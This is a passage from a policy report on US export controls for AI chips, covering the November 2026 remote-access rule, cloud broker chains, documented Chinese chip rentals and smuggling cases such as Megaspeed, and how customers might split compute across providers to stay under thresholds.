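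Both sides can cite the government's guidance. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that the headquarters-based requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed. The guidance also reassured genuine data center operators that they didn't have to stop their existing use of the chips if they were otherwise following the regulations. Less than six months later, many of them have a 90-day deadline. An operator that signed a three-year contract in good faith must get a license, cut off its customer, or risk its future supply of chips.

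The rule is also unusual in who wrote it. In its press release, BIS (2026) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule is equally binding, but it may be harder to interpret, since companies will take questions about the threshold to an agency that didn't choose the wording.

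### The first weeks

The rule had been in force for only 16 days by December 5, but it was already affecting business. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule came out. The figure combines deals that may resume once a license arrives with deals that are dead, so it is a better measure of how cautious companies have become than of how much computing power Chinese customers have lost. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, published in SemiAnalysis's newsletter, that suppliers and investors are holding back from anything connected with China. If so, some Chinese customers may be losing access even to amounts below the threshold, because a lender or landlord doesn't want to calculate whether a deal falls under it.

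Some of the delays should end soon. Shipments that were already on their way on November 19 can go ahead under certain conditions if they finish by December 21. The February deadline for existing services will be a better test of the rule, because by then operators will have had to apply for licenses or decide to do without them.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies to move their training back to China and run their finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The rule covers both training and inference, but inference is much easier to fit under the threshold. A large training run needs thousands of chips that work closely together, while separate groups of a few hundred chips can each serve different customers. The rule limits this kind of splitting by counting linked data centers as one.

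The rule does not affect training on chips that are already in China. Nanos and colleagues say their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips reaching the country. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would equal about 1.1 million H100s, or some 1,400 times the number needed to exceed the remote-access threshold. The true count depends on the models of chip and on what the power figure includes. Even if this estimate were several times too high, the smuggled chips would offer far more computing power than any one rental that the new rule allows without a license. The five-country requirement is the part of the rule that addresses smuggling, and it can only affect future shipments.

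### The Remote Access Security Act

Because the rule works through chip licenses, it covers remote access only when somebody exports or transfers a chip abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule's target as computing power in foreign data centers. A US cloud company that installs chips in Virginia doesn't export them, so it could apparently rent them to a Chinese customer without a license under section 744.24.

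The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would address remote access more directly. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the export regulations, to let the government control a foreign person's remote access to a restricted item as well as the item's movement. Officials could then require a license even without a shipment or transfer, and the chip's location would matter less. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it was not yet law in early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending legislation.

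The bill would also give the government a firmer legal basis for regulating cloud access. A future administration could drop the remote-access rule as quickly as the current one abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. It could also decline to use the bill's powers, but if the bill became law, companies could no longer cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions to argue that export law does not cover remote access at all.

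## How a broker separates the facility from the use

Suppose an official wants to know whether anyone is training a large model in a particular data center. Under a facility rule, the official asks the owner what the building is for, and the owner truthfully answers "general computing". Under an end-use rule, the duty falls on the user, but the official may not know who that is, or may have no power over a user in another country. A broker between the owner and the user can truthfully say that it didn't plan the building and doesn't know what its customer runs.

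Nobody here has lied. Each contract passes on computing power in return for money, and usually neither side has to pass on anything about the building's purpose or the next customer in line. The gap is widest with a neutral broker, which neither chooses nor inspects its customers' workloads. ("Neutral" describes a way of doing business and isn't a legal category.)

### What each kind of broker sees

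| Broker | What the contract passes | What the firm can observe | What it normally records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation landlord | Space, power and cooling | Power draw, deliveries, visitors | Tenant, electricity used, entry logs |
| Chip lessor | Possession of servers, but not ownership | Payments, and the servers if it inspects them | Lessee, serial numbers, agreed location |
| Neocloud | Use of servers that it runs | Chips in use, power, network traffic | Customer, chip-hours, technical data |
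| Cloud reseller | Capacity on another company's servers | Its buyer's orders and usage totals | Buyer, invoices |
| Spot marketplace | Short rentals, often from many owners | Offers, matches, running time | Account, payment, machine used |
| Provider of models through an API | Answers from a model that it runs | Questions and answers | Account, amount of text processed, sometimes the text |

In *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, written before the remote-access rule, the law firm GT warns that it may no longer be safe for colocation landlords to treat export controls as only their tenants' problem. US controls apply to a chip for as long as it exists, and a landlord could be liable for restricted chips or sanctioned users that a tenant or sub-tenant brings into the building. GT suggests asking tenants for the chips' export classification and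 license details, and writing audit and termination rights into contracts. These measures can give a landlord information that an electricity meter would not.

When the use of chips in a foreign data center changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer" to get a license. A landlord that never has possession of the chips could argue that only its tenant can transfer them. A chip lessor is more likely to need a license, because shipping servers abroad or leasing them to a new user can require one. Between shipments and new leases, the lessor relies on the lessee, which may rent out the servers without telling it.

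The license duty fits a neocloud best, since it runs the chips and signs up the customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that a neocloud also has some choice over how much it sees. On a managed server, the provider runs a layer of software underneath the customer's own. On a "bare metal" server, the customer is responsible for all the software, although the provider still controls the network.

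The remote-access rule covers indirect access, but a reseller may have no chips, so the duty to get a license probably stays with the company that has them. The same probably applies to a spot marketplace that only matches buyers with owners. A marketplace that rents out machines in its own name is closer to a neocloud, but it has far less time to look into each customer. A license application would take much longer than a rental that lasts an afternoon.

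A company that offers a model through an API knows the most about how the model is used, because it chose the model and receives the prompts. If it also developed the model, it may have duties under the EU's AI Act. It is unsettled whether the US remote-access rule covers its customers. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, although they think similar duties could help there. If the API company rents its chips, the cloud provider sees a single customer with a lot of internet traffic, but not the people sending the prompts.

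### Four companies and a thousand chips

An example with four invented companies shows how the information gets lost. Alder owns a data center in Portugal. Birch, a neocloud, keeps 2,000 H100s there and rents 1,000 of them to Cedar, a reseller in Dubai. Cedar rents all 1,000 to Dogwood, a Singapore company whose parent is in Beijing, and Dogwood uses them to train a general-purpose model.

| Company | Customer it knows | What it can tell about Dogwood's work |
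|---|---|---|
| Alder | Birch | The site draws up to 2.8 MW |
| Birch | Cedar | 1,000 connected chips are busy day and night |
| Cedar | Dogwood | The size of the bill |
| Dogwood | Has none | Everything |

The contract between Birch and Cedar doesn't name the end user. Birch has technical evidence of a large training run but doesn't know whose it is, while Cedar knows who the end user is but has little technical evidence. Running at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, the chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 292 days. If Dogwood plans to sell the model in Europe, it has to notify the European Commission, which otherwise may never learn about the model.

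The rental is also above the threshold in the US remote-access rule, so Birch would need a license if it knew about Dogwood. Birch has to check who owns its customers, but if Cedar's owners are a family in Dubai, it will find nothing wrong. To learn about Dogwood, Birch would have to ask who Cedar's customers are.

Cedar has a good commercial reason not to answer. Suppose it pays Birch $2 per chip-hour and charges Dogwood $2.30. Over a year it pays Birch $17.5 million and keeps $2.6 million, which it could lose if Birch learned Dogwood's name and offered Dogwood the chips directly for $2.20. Cedar would want the same secrecy if its customer were a Danish hospital, so a confidentiality clause is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

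A law would restore the missing knowledge if it required anyone reselling more than a set amount of computing power to tell the company running the chips who will use them and who ultimately owns that user. If Cedar sold to a second reseller, that reseller would have the same duty, so Dogwood's name would still reach Birch. To protect Cedar's margin, the law could forbid Birch from using the name to sell to Dogwood directly.

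Requiring Cedar only to identify its own customer would achieve less. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, took that approach by directing the Commerce Department to require foreign resellers of US cloud services to identify their customers (Heim and Egan, 2023, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*). Under such a rule, Dogwood's name could be on file in Dubai while Birch, which can see the training run, still knew only Cedar's identity.

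US chip sales to China offer a closer precedent. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing license applications for exports of NVIDIA's H200, a successor to the H100, case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register require the final recipient of the chips to screen remote users and keep out unauthorized ones. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, add that the licenses require disclosure of prospective remote users. They doubt that US officials can check this well inside China, where shell companies can hide who benefits. A false name would defeat the duty on Cedar too, but then Cedar or Dogwood would have to lie, whereas today they can just say nothing.

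### Can a broker be neutral?

Brokers have good reasons not to look at what their customers run, because customers put trade secrets and personal data on rented machines. Heim and colleagues report that providers don't access this data without permission unless they need to do so to keep the machines working or the law compels them. The researchers favor more oversight of AI developers, but they consider it unacceptable to require that providers have direct access to customers' code and data.

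Another argument is that access would be less open if brokers judged the merits of each project, because a few companies would have a say in who gets to build AI. Large cloud companies can also afford screening more easily than small ones, so heavy screening duties could strengthen the companies that already dominate the market.

Brokers can also compare themselves to phone companies, which don't listen to calls, and landlords, who don't read their tenants' mail. But phone companies and other carriers have many duties that don't require such intrusion. Heim and colleagues point out that airlines must verify passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding, and that some governments make phone companies keep data on their customers' activities. An airline can do all of this without knowing why its passengers are traveling. Cloud companies already have comparable duties, such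 as reporting child sexual abuse material.

Large brokers also know more about their customers, and have more discretion, than the comparison suggests. They bill by volume, so Birch knows how many chips Cedar has rented and for how long. They choose large customers individually, and Birch is unlikely to sign a contract worth $17.5 million a year without checking that Cedar can pay. They can also cut off service. Heim and Egan contrast this with selling chips, where the seller's control over the user ends at the first sale. Heim and colleagues call providers "both intermediaries and agents" because providers set their own prices and select their customers.

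A company can also abandon neutrality when it cares enough about the outcome. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that large technology companies act as a "Digital Switzerland" and refuse to take sides in cyberattacks. Five years later it was helping to defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia.

*Governing Through the Cloud* would give compute providers four jobs: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing rules by limiting or stopping service. For example, before renting out enough chips for a very large training run, a provider could ask for proof that the developer had notified the government. To protect privacy, providers would watch only the few customers big enough to build the most advanced models, and could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The paper rates record keeping and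 cutting off accounts as highly feasible today, but says providers can't yet check details such as the training data without looking at the customer's code or data.

The paper also calls for governments to supervise the providers through spot checks and perhaps licenses. Its main concern is providers that are part of the same company as the developer, or closely tied to it, since provider and developer would both profit from false reports.

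The proposal's basic model has a single provider between the developer and the regulator, which suits a developer that rents directly from a large cloud company. In the invented chain, Birch could do all four jobs conscientiously for its customer, Cedar, and never hear of Dogwood. The proposal therefore needs something like the duty to pass names back up the chain.

Tang and Tran took up the same questions two years later for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They agree that cloud companies can measure use and could cut it off, but they cite reports that customers linked to China have hidden their identities behind intermediaries in permissive countries. They also give more weight to the burden on lawful users. To find one customer behind many accounts, a provider would have to compare payments, access times and patterns of use, and most of the people it watched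 would be researchers, start-ups and ordinary businesses. Some members of the institute's working group answered that a threshold aimed at the largest clusters would leave nearly all of these users alone.

GT gives brokers a more practical reason to ask questions. It advises data center operators that an intermediary's refusal to provide information may be a red flag, and that an intermediary's failure to get the information typically won't protect an operator that ignores red flags.

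Brokers have a good case for staying neutral about what customers run, but a poor one for ignoring who their large customers are. Birch can leave Dogwood's program alone and still ask who will use 1,000 of its chips. That question would be excessive for a student who rents one chip for an hour, so the duty to ask should depend on how much computing power a customer rents.

### Avoidance, evasion and smuggling

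The law treats avoidance, evasion and smuggling very differently, although people often call any way around a chip rule a loophole. Avoidance is lawful and means arranging business so that a rule doesn't apply. Evasion means hiding facts that would make it apply, and smuggling means moving the chips illegally. A simple test for avoidance is whether the plan would still work if the regulator knew everything about it.

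Suppose Dogwood cuts its rental from 1,000 H100s to 757, just below the US threshold, and openly says why. This is avoidance, as long as no other customer's chips count toward the same total. Renting the other 243 through a company that falsely denies any connection with Dogwood would be evasion. Buying 1,000 chips in Malaysia and shipping them to Beijing with false papers would be smuggling.

A contract can also go from avoidance to evasion without anyone changing it. Suppose Birch and Cedar signed a two-year contract in January 2026 that lets Cedar keep its customers' names confidential, and Dogwood began renting chips through Cedar that month. Apart from special rules on weapons and military intelligence, US export controls didn't yet restrict such rentals, so the arrangement was lawful avoidance, even if all four companies knew that Dogwood needed a license to buy the same chips.

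The remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and Birch had until February 17, 2027 to get a license to continue the service. If Cedar names Dogwood and Birch gets the license, the contract stays lawful. If Cedar withholds the name so that Birch won't apply, the confidentiality clause now hides the fact that makes a license necessary, and the arrangement becomes evasion even though the chips, the price and the wording of the contract haven't changed.

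Birch might instead learn about Dogwood and openly continue without a license. That wouldn't be evasion, because Birch wouldn't be hiding anything, but it would risk "future export restrictions" under the rule.

BIS's press release says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to "circumvent" existing restrictions. "Circumvent" can mean either legal avoidance or illegal evasion, and it makes the earlier rentals sound worse than they were under the agency's published opinions. According to GT, the maximum civil penalty if those rentals were illegal would be about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If officials counted one year of Birch's contract as the transaction, the maximum would be about $35 million.

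Governments also need a different remedy for each. They can stop avoidance by rewriting the rule, as the United States did in November, but a new rule does little about evasion unless investigators can get records from companies like Cedar. To stop smuggling, governments need to track the chips themselves. Success against one method can also increase another. Tang and Tran warn that if renting becomes harder, some customers may try to obtain chips instead, including smuggled ones.

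## Documented renting, leasing and resale through intermediaries

Since at least 2023, Chinese companies have rented advanced NVIDIA chips that they couldn't buy. Documented cases range in size from a lease of about 2,300 chips to a cloud company's import of 136,000. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, who often rely on unnamed sources. Company filings, customs records and government statements support parts of it. No court judgment has settled the facts of any of these rentals.

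### The first reports

The United States put the Chinese voice-recognition company iFlytek on a sanctions list in 2019. In 2023, unnamed employees told the Financial Times that iFlytek was renting NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, and training on other companies' clusters. According to ForkLog's *Media*, a summary of that report, the employees found renting expensive but workable. The sanctions restricted shipments to iFlytek, and the US government's published view was that renting out computing capacity didn't count as a shipment.

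American companies offered such rentals too. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses were offering Chinese customers, including AI start-ups, the use of NVIDIA chips outside China. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took advantage of a simpler gap. Gardizy explained in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that US rules didn't stop Chinese companies from buying or renting the chips if they used them inside the United States. The remote-access rule of November 2026 apparently leaves that gap open for rentals.

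A large cloud company that signs up a Chinese start-up knows who its customer is. Providers are less likely to know this on the decentralized rental services that Zuhair describes in *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips*. These services work like spot marketplaces and leave much less evidence for journalists or investigators to find.

### Training moves to Southeast Asia

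In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. According to MEXC, Chinese companies then steadily increased their training abroad, mostly by leasing capacity from data centers in Southeast Asia with non-Chinese owners. The owner's nationality mattered because a Chinese-owned data center would have needed a US license to buy the chips, even in Malaysia or Singapore.

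Tom's Hardware names ByteDance and Alibaba as the most visible companies training models this way. A month after the H20 restrictions, the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and its country quotas, so Chinese companies could keep using H100s abroad as long as a compliant third party owned and managed them. The main exception was training for weapons or military intelligence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned about that month. The Chinese government also limited the use of NVIDIA chips at home by banning foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers.

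Renting has practical drawbacks. In an article about Chinese developers who hoped to rent Rubin, NVIDIA's latest generation of chips, Tom's Hardware lists small allocations, queues, delays in sending data across borders, and limited freedom to adapt the machines. These make renting a poorer substitute for owning when supply is scattered or uncertain, but a developer that can rent enough chips in one place may still train a large model without much trouble.

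The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 server racks to lease out, paying a seller called Aivres about $100 million. The racks held 2,304 chips, 72 in each, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. 3DTested, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Indosat didn't buy the racks until it had a customer. Aivres found the customer, a Chinese start-up called INF Tech, whose founder also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Representatives of the university reportedly attended the negotiations.

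If each chip has a TPP of about 36,000, like the B200, the racks have a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold in the November rule. Running at 40% of their theoretical 8-bit speed, they could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about four weeks. The deal was still small compared with the largest American data centers.

The seller in this case knew both the buyer and the final user because it had introduced them. That made the deal easy to understand but may also have made it legally riskier, because US officials could argue that the chips were "for" a Chinese company under the 2023 license requirement. Under the November rule there would be less room to argue. A repeat of the deal would need a license both because the chips are going to Indonesia and because the seller knows about a Chinese user above the threshold.

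### Megaspeed

The best-documented intermediary is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). In 2023 it separated from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that Megaspeed quickly bought $2 billion worth of NVIDIA chips. Most came through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States had sanctioned for helping China's military.

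Later customs records show even larger purchases. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator. The shipments contained 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. If half the chips, or 68,000, were B200s, those alone would have a total TPP of about 2.4 billion, which is 200 times the threshold in the November rule.

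Thairath Online describes Megaspeed as a neocloud and names Alibaba as one of its main customers. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which draws on documents that Bloomberg reviewed, Alibaba rented through a shell company in Singapore that it ultimately owned through a company in the Cayman Islands. Anyone who checked only the name on Megaspeed's contract would have found the shell company and not Alibaba.

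Renting in its own name would generally have been legal too, so Alibaba may have used this structure to avoid publicity or to protect itself in case the rules changed. The Next Web reports that buyers of the chips rarely name their Chinese clients, and that the clients avoid being associated with the deals even though the rules allow them.

Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions also helped finance Speedmatrix, a company in Malaysia with ties to Megaspeed, according to Singapore business filings described in Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). A tenant doesn't usually finance companies tied to its landlord, but the financing alone doesn't prove that Speedmatrix bought chips for Alibaba.

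Critics of Megaspeed often run several different accusations together, although the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Accusation | Evidence | Reply or outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba | Documents reviewed by Bloomberg | Generally lawful at the time |
| Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China | Official suspicion, and a gap between the chips it imported and the hardware it installed | Megaspeed denies it; NVIDIA has said it found no evidence; no reported charges |
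| People made false declarations when buying servers | Singapore police and customs investigation | Insufficient evidence against one former executive; inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue |

The gap between imports and installed hardware justifies investigation, but it could have an innocent explanation. Chips can sit in a warehouse until a building or power connection is ready, or run at a site that outsiders haven't found. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* noted that only two employees were at Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday. This is weaker evidence than the gap, because a company that runs data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia doesn't need many people at its head office.

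A separate legal question is who ultimately owned Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent was in China when Megaspeed bought the chips, its suppliers needed a license regardless of whether or how Megaspeed used them. Megaspeed's origins in a Chinese gaming company make the question reasonable, but they don't establish who owned it at the time.

### What the investigations have found

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments disclosed this in a joint statement on November 16,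 2026, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that split from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion of NVIDIA hardware, the New York Times reported in October 2025. It placed chips in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, which reportedly served customers in China remotely. US export rules generally allowed that kind of remote access, but sending the restricted chips to China would have required a license. The US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the rules, according to the Times. NVIDIA said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted.

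On November 25 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex and Speedmatrix, on the Entity List. Anyone supplying them with items covered by US export rules now needs a license, and officials will presume that applications should be refused. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. The listing includes no finding that any of them did so. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to defend its rights.

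Singapore's police and customs service had opened their own investigation in February 2025. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, explains that the country doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Renting chips to Alibaba or sending them to China therefore isn't an offense in Singapore merely because it breaks a US rule. Lying about a purchase can be an offense, so investigators looked for false declarations.

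*Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore authorities didn't find enough evidence against Huang, partly because they had received limited information. Singapore had asked about the American server maker Super Micro in 2025 and received little help. Police did warn Huang for knowingly giving them inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning.

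Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025. In AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026), the company welcomed appropriate scrutiny and announced an internal investigation. Bot Mutiny reports that Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers for the investigation and says no verifiable evidence supports the claims in the press. The investigation could turn up useful records, but Megaspeed is paying for it and can decide what to publish.

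Enforcement against Megaspeed was slow. NVIDIA stopped selling to the company about a year after the US investigation began, and BIS took another 17 months to put it on the Entity List. Officials may have had good reasons to wait, such as protecting the criminal investigation. But a customer that rented 12,000 H100s for those 17 months could have trained several models above the EU's threshold.

### The review after Kimi K3

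In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining NVIDIA's best hardware and using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that the official hadn't coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. A few days later BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI companies were reaching NVIDIA chips abroad.

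The staff set out to list the countries where black markets were moving restricted chips into China, and those where Chinese companies were renting the chips. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because the renting was legal. The November rule addresses each problem in a separate part.

The review is good evidence that US officials were worried about renting, but Kimi K3 is weak evidence of how much renting took place. A developer can build a strong model with better algorithms, Chinese chips or smuggled hardware, as well as with a rented cluster in Thailand. The official mentioned two of these routes in the accusation but didn't show how much either contributed.

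Until then the administration had changed its position repeatedly. The Commerce Department had shelved draft rules that included limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and President Trump had allowed exports to China of the H200, a chip that officials said smugglers were moving. A company that signed a lease in Malaysia in early 2026 could reasonably have expected the rules to loosen.

### Reserving capacity before the rule

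On November 12, a week before the remote-access rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve NVIDIA capacity abroad. Its three unnamed sources said that a major Chinese cloud company had internally discussed doing so, and that other companies had already contacted data center operators. Smaller AI developers were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia.

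The companies feared that the scandal at NVIDIA would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. The House had passed it in January by 369 votes to 22. The new restrictions came instead from the executive branch, much sooner than the Senate could have acted.

The sources reported only discussions and inquiries, not contracts, and didn't name the companies or say how many chips they wanted. Reserving chips early wouldn't have helped much, because existing services above the threshold also need a license by February 2027. Supply has also tightened because NVIDIA has told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

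### Smuggled chips are a separate matter

Many reports describe chip renting and smuggling together, and some companies appear in accounts of both. Renting differs from smuggling in that the chips stay where they are and only data crosses the border.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert servers with NVIDIA chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial share went to China. None of the three has been convicted.

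Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified the company as a Bangkok firm important to Thailand's national AI effort. Its unnamed sources said Alibaba was among several final customers. This claim is much more serious than the one about Alibaba's rentals in Malaysia, but the public evidence for it is weaker because no documents like those in the Megaspeed case support it.

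An earlier case in Singapore shows how hard it can be to tell lawful renting from smuggling. In February 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reported that the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said the servers might contain NVIDIA chips but that he didn't know whether Malaysia was their final destination. If the servers stayed in Malaysia, a cloud company might have rented them out lawfully, even if somebody had lied to get them, but if they went on to China, it was probably smuggling. The paperwork for the first part of the journey could look the same in both cases.

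The two markets also react to the same news. Two sources told Reuters that traders in China's gray market had begun stockpiling restricted chips in November because they expected a crackdown on smuggling. A US-blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the military had bought H200s the month before, according to procurement records. Such a buyer may have little use for a rented cluster if its work is too sensitive to send abroad.

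### Permitted by design, or a loophole?

Before the November rule, NVIDIA defended the rental business, telling Wccftech that the export rules allow clouds outside the controlled countries "by design" (*NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*). It said that winning those clouds' business would bring the United States tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs. It added that the country had already given up the Chinese market to foreign competitors through export controls and must not lose the rest of Asia too.

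NVIDIA was right about the law as BIS had published it, but its "by design" claim is more doubtful. BIS first said in 2009 that cloud computing fell outside its rules, more than a decade before it restricted AI chips, so it can't have had today's AI data centers in mind. The claim is stronger for the period after May 2025, when officials knew about the rentals and chose to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

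People who call renting a loophole point to the purpose of the controls. The United States restricts chip sales to limit what Chinese developers can build, but a developer that rents a large enough cluster can build much the same model on rented chips. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the November rule as closing a loophole in this sense. The word can also suggest that the customers did something wrong, but in most known rental cases there is no evidence that they broke a rule.

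NVIDIA's commercial argument also has a weakness. The Next Web says that Chinese demand is a big driver of the data center boom in Southeast Asia, so some of the revenue NVIDIA wants to protect comes indirectly from the customers the chip controls were meant to hold back. NVIDIA's best reply is that a foreign chipmaker would otherwise take the business and the Chinese developers would get their computing anyway. That depends on whether the competitor's chips are good enough and plentiful enough, and NVIDIA doesn't address this in its statement.

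NVIDIA also said that its operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before it receives any products, even through another manufacturer. So suppliers had a chance to examine the intermediaries, and in Indonesia the seller chose the tenant. But clearing a cloud company doesn't clear its customers, and in the Megaspeed case there were two more companies between the cloud company and Alibaba.

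### How much computing do Chinese companies rent?

The best-known figures don't measure rented computing.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it doesn't measure renting |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 chips | Indosat's purchase for INF Tech | Covers a single lease |
| 136,000 chips | Megaspeed's imports | Includes chips it hadn't installed or had rented to others |
| $2.5 billion of servers | Purchases in the Super Micro case | Concerns alleged smuggling, and includes servers that may not have gone to China |
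| More than 1.5 gigawatts | Restricted chips that reached China, according to SemiAnalysis | Describes chips in China, not abroad |

Customs records offer one way to make an estimate. For any cloud company:

Rented chips = chips imported × share installed × share rented to Chinese customers

If Megaspeed installed half of its 136,000 chips and rented half of those to Chinese customers, it rented them 34,000 chips. If both shares were 90%, the total would be about 110,000. These shares are invented, but they show how wide the range is even for a company whose imports are unusually well documented. An estimate for all Chinese renting would need the number of chips, the share installed and the share of those rented to Chinese customers for every cloud company in the region. It would also need to include rentals in the United States, Japan and Europe, which Asian customs records don't cover.

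Estimating how much computing the customers got would also require knowing the length of each contract. Cloud companies have this information in their billing records but have little reason to publish it.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Journalists found Megaspeed because it bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, imported them under its own name and had connections that were recorded in Singapore filings. They learned about the Indonesian lease from people familiar with the negotiations. A reseller that rents 500 chips at a time from several ordinary cloud companies would import nothing, and reporters might never notice it. The documented rentals were mostly legal and went through companies that suppliers knew, but that may be because such rentals are the easiest to document.

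## Splitting compute across providers, sites and companies

A customer that rents 500 H100s from each of ten cloud companies has 5,000 chips, but each company's records show only 500. Any threshold gives people a reason to split their computing this way, because it applies only to the total that officials count together.

| What the customer divides by | What each part looks like | What the division costs |
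|---|---|---|
| Site | A smaller cluster in each building | Slower connections between the parts |
| Provider | An ordinary rental from each company | Slower connections, and several contracts and software systems |
| Subsidiary | A different customer name on each contract | Legal and accounting fees |
| Period | A shorter job each time | Saving the work and loading it again |

Dividing a training run among subsidiaries needs no technical change, since the chips can stay in one room. Dividing it across rental periods is nearly as easy, because a developer can save a half-trained model at the end of one rental and continue in the next. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider this the simplest and most affordable way to split a training run.

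### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose a customer needs an amount of computing C, and a rule applies only above a limit T for each site, customer or contract. The customer then needs at least this many units, rounded up:

Units = C ÷ T

Splitting also wastes some computing. If only a share e of it does useful work, the number rises:

Units = C ÷ (e × T)

The customer then has to weigh the extra cost against the burden of obeying the rule. Few companies would split a training run across 20 providers to avoid filling in a form, but some might do it to avoid a ban.

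Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples in 100 days takes about 14,000 H100s. Under the US remote-access rule, a site can rent at most 757 H100s to a covered customer without a license. The developer would need at least 19 separate sites to stay under that limit, or 31 if splitting the training wasted 40% of the computing.

The work of running the finished model is much easier to divide. If the model answers 600 million questions a day, it needs about 7,000 H100s, which fit into ten groups of 757 or fewer. The groups don't have to exchange anything, because a simple program can send each question to whichever group has spare capacity. At 8 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up 400 gigabytes, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so every server can hold a complete copy. A regulator would have to set the limit below the capacity of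 a single server to make this kind of splitting technically difficult.

Splitting compute across providers doesn't avoid every rule. The EU's threshold applies to all the compute behind a model, so a developer that uses ten providers has the same duties as one that uses a single provider. But if the developer doesn't report the model, each provider may see too little of the run to notice that it crossed the threshold.

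### Training across distant sites

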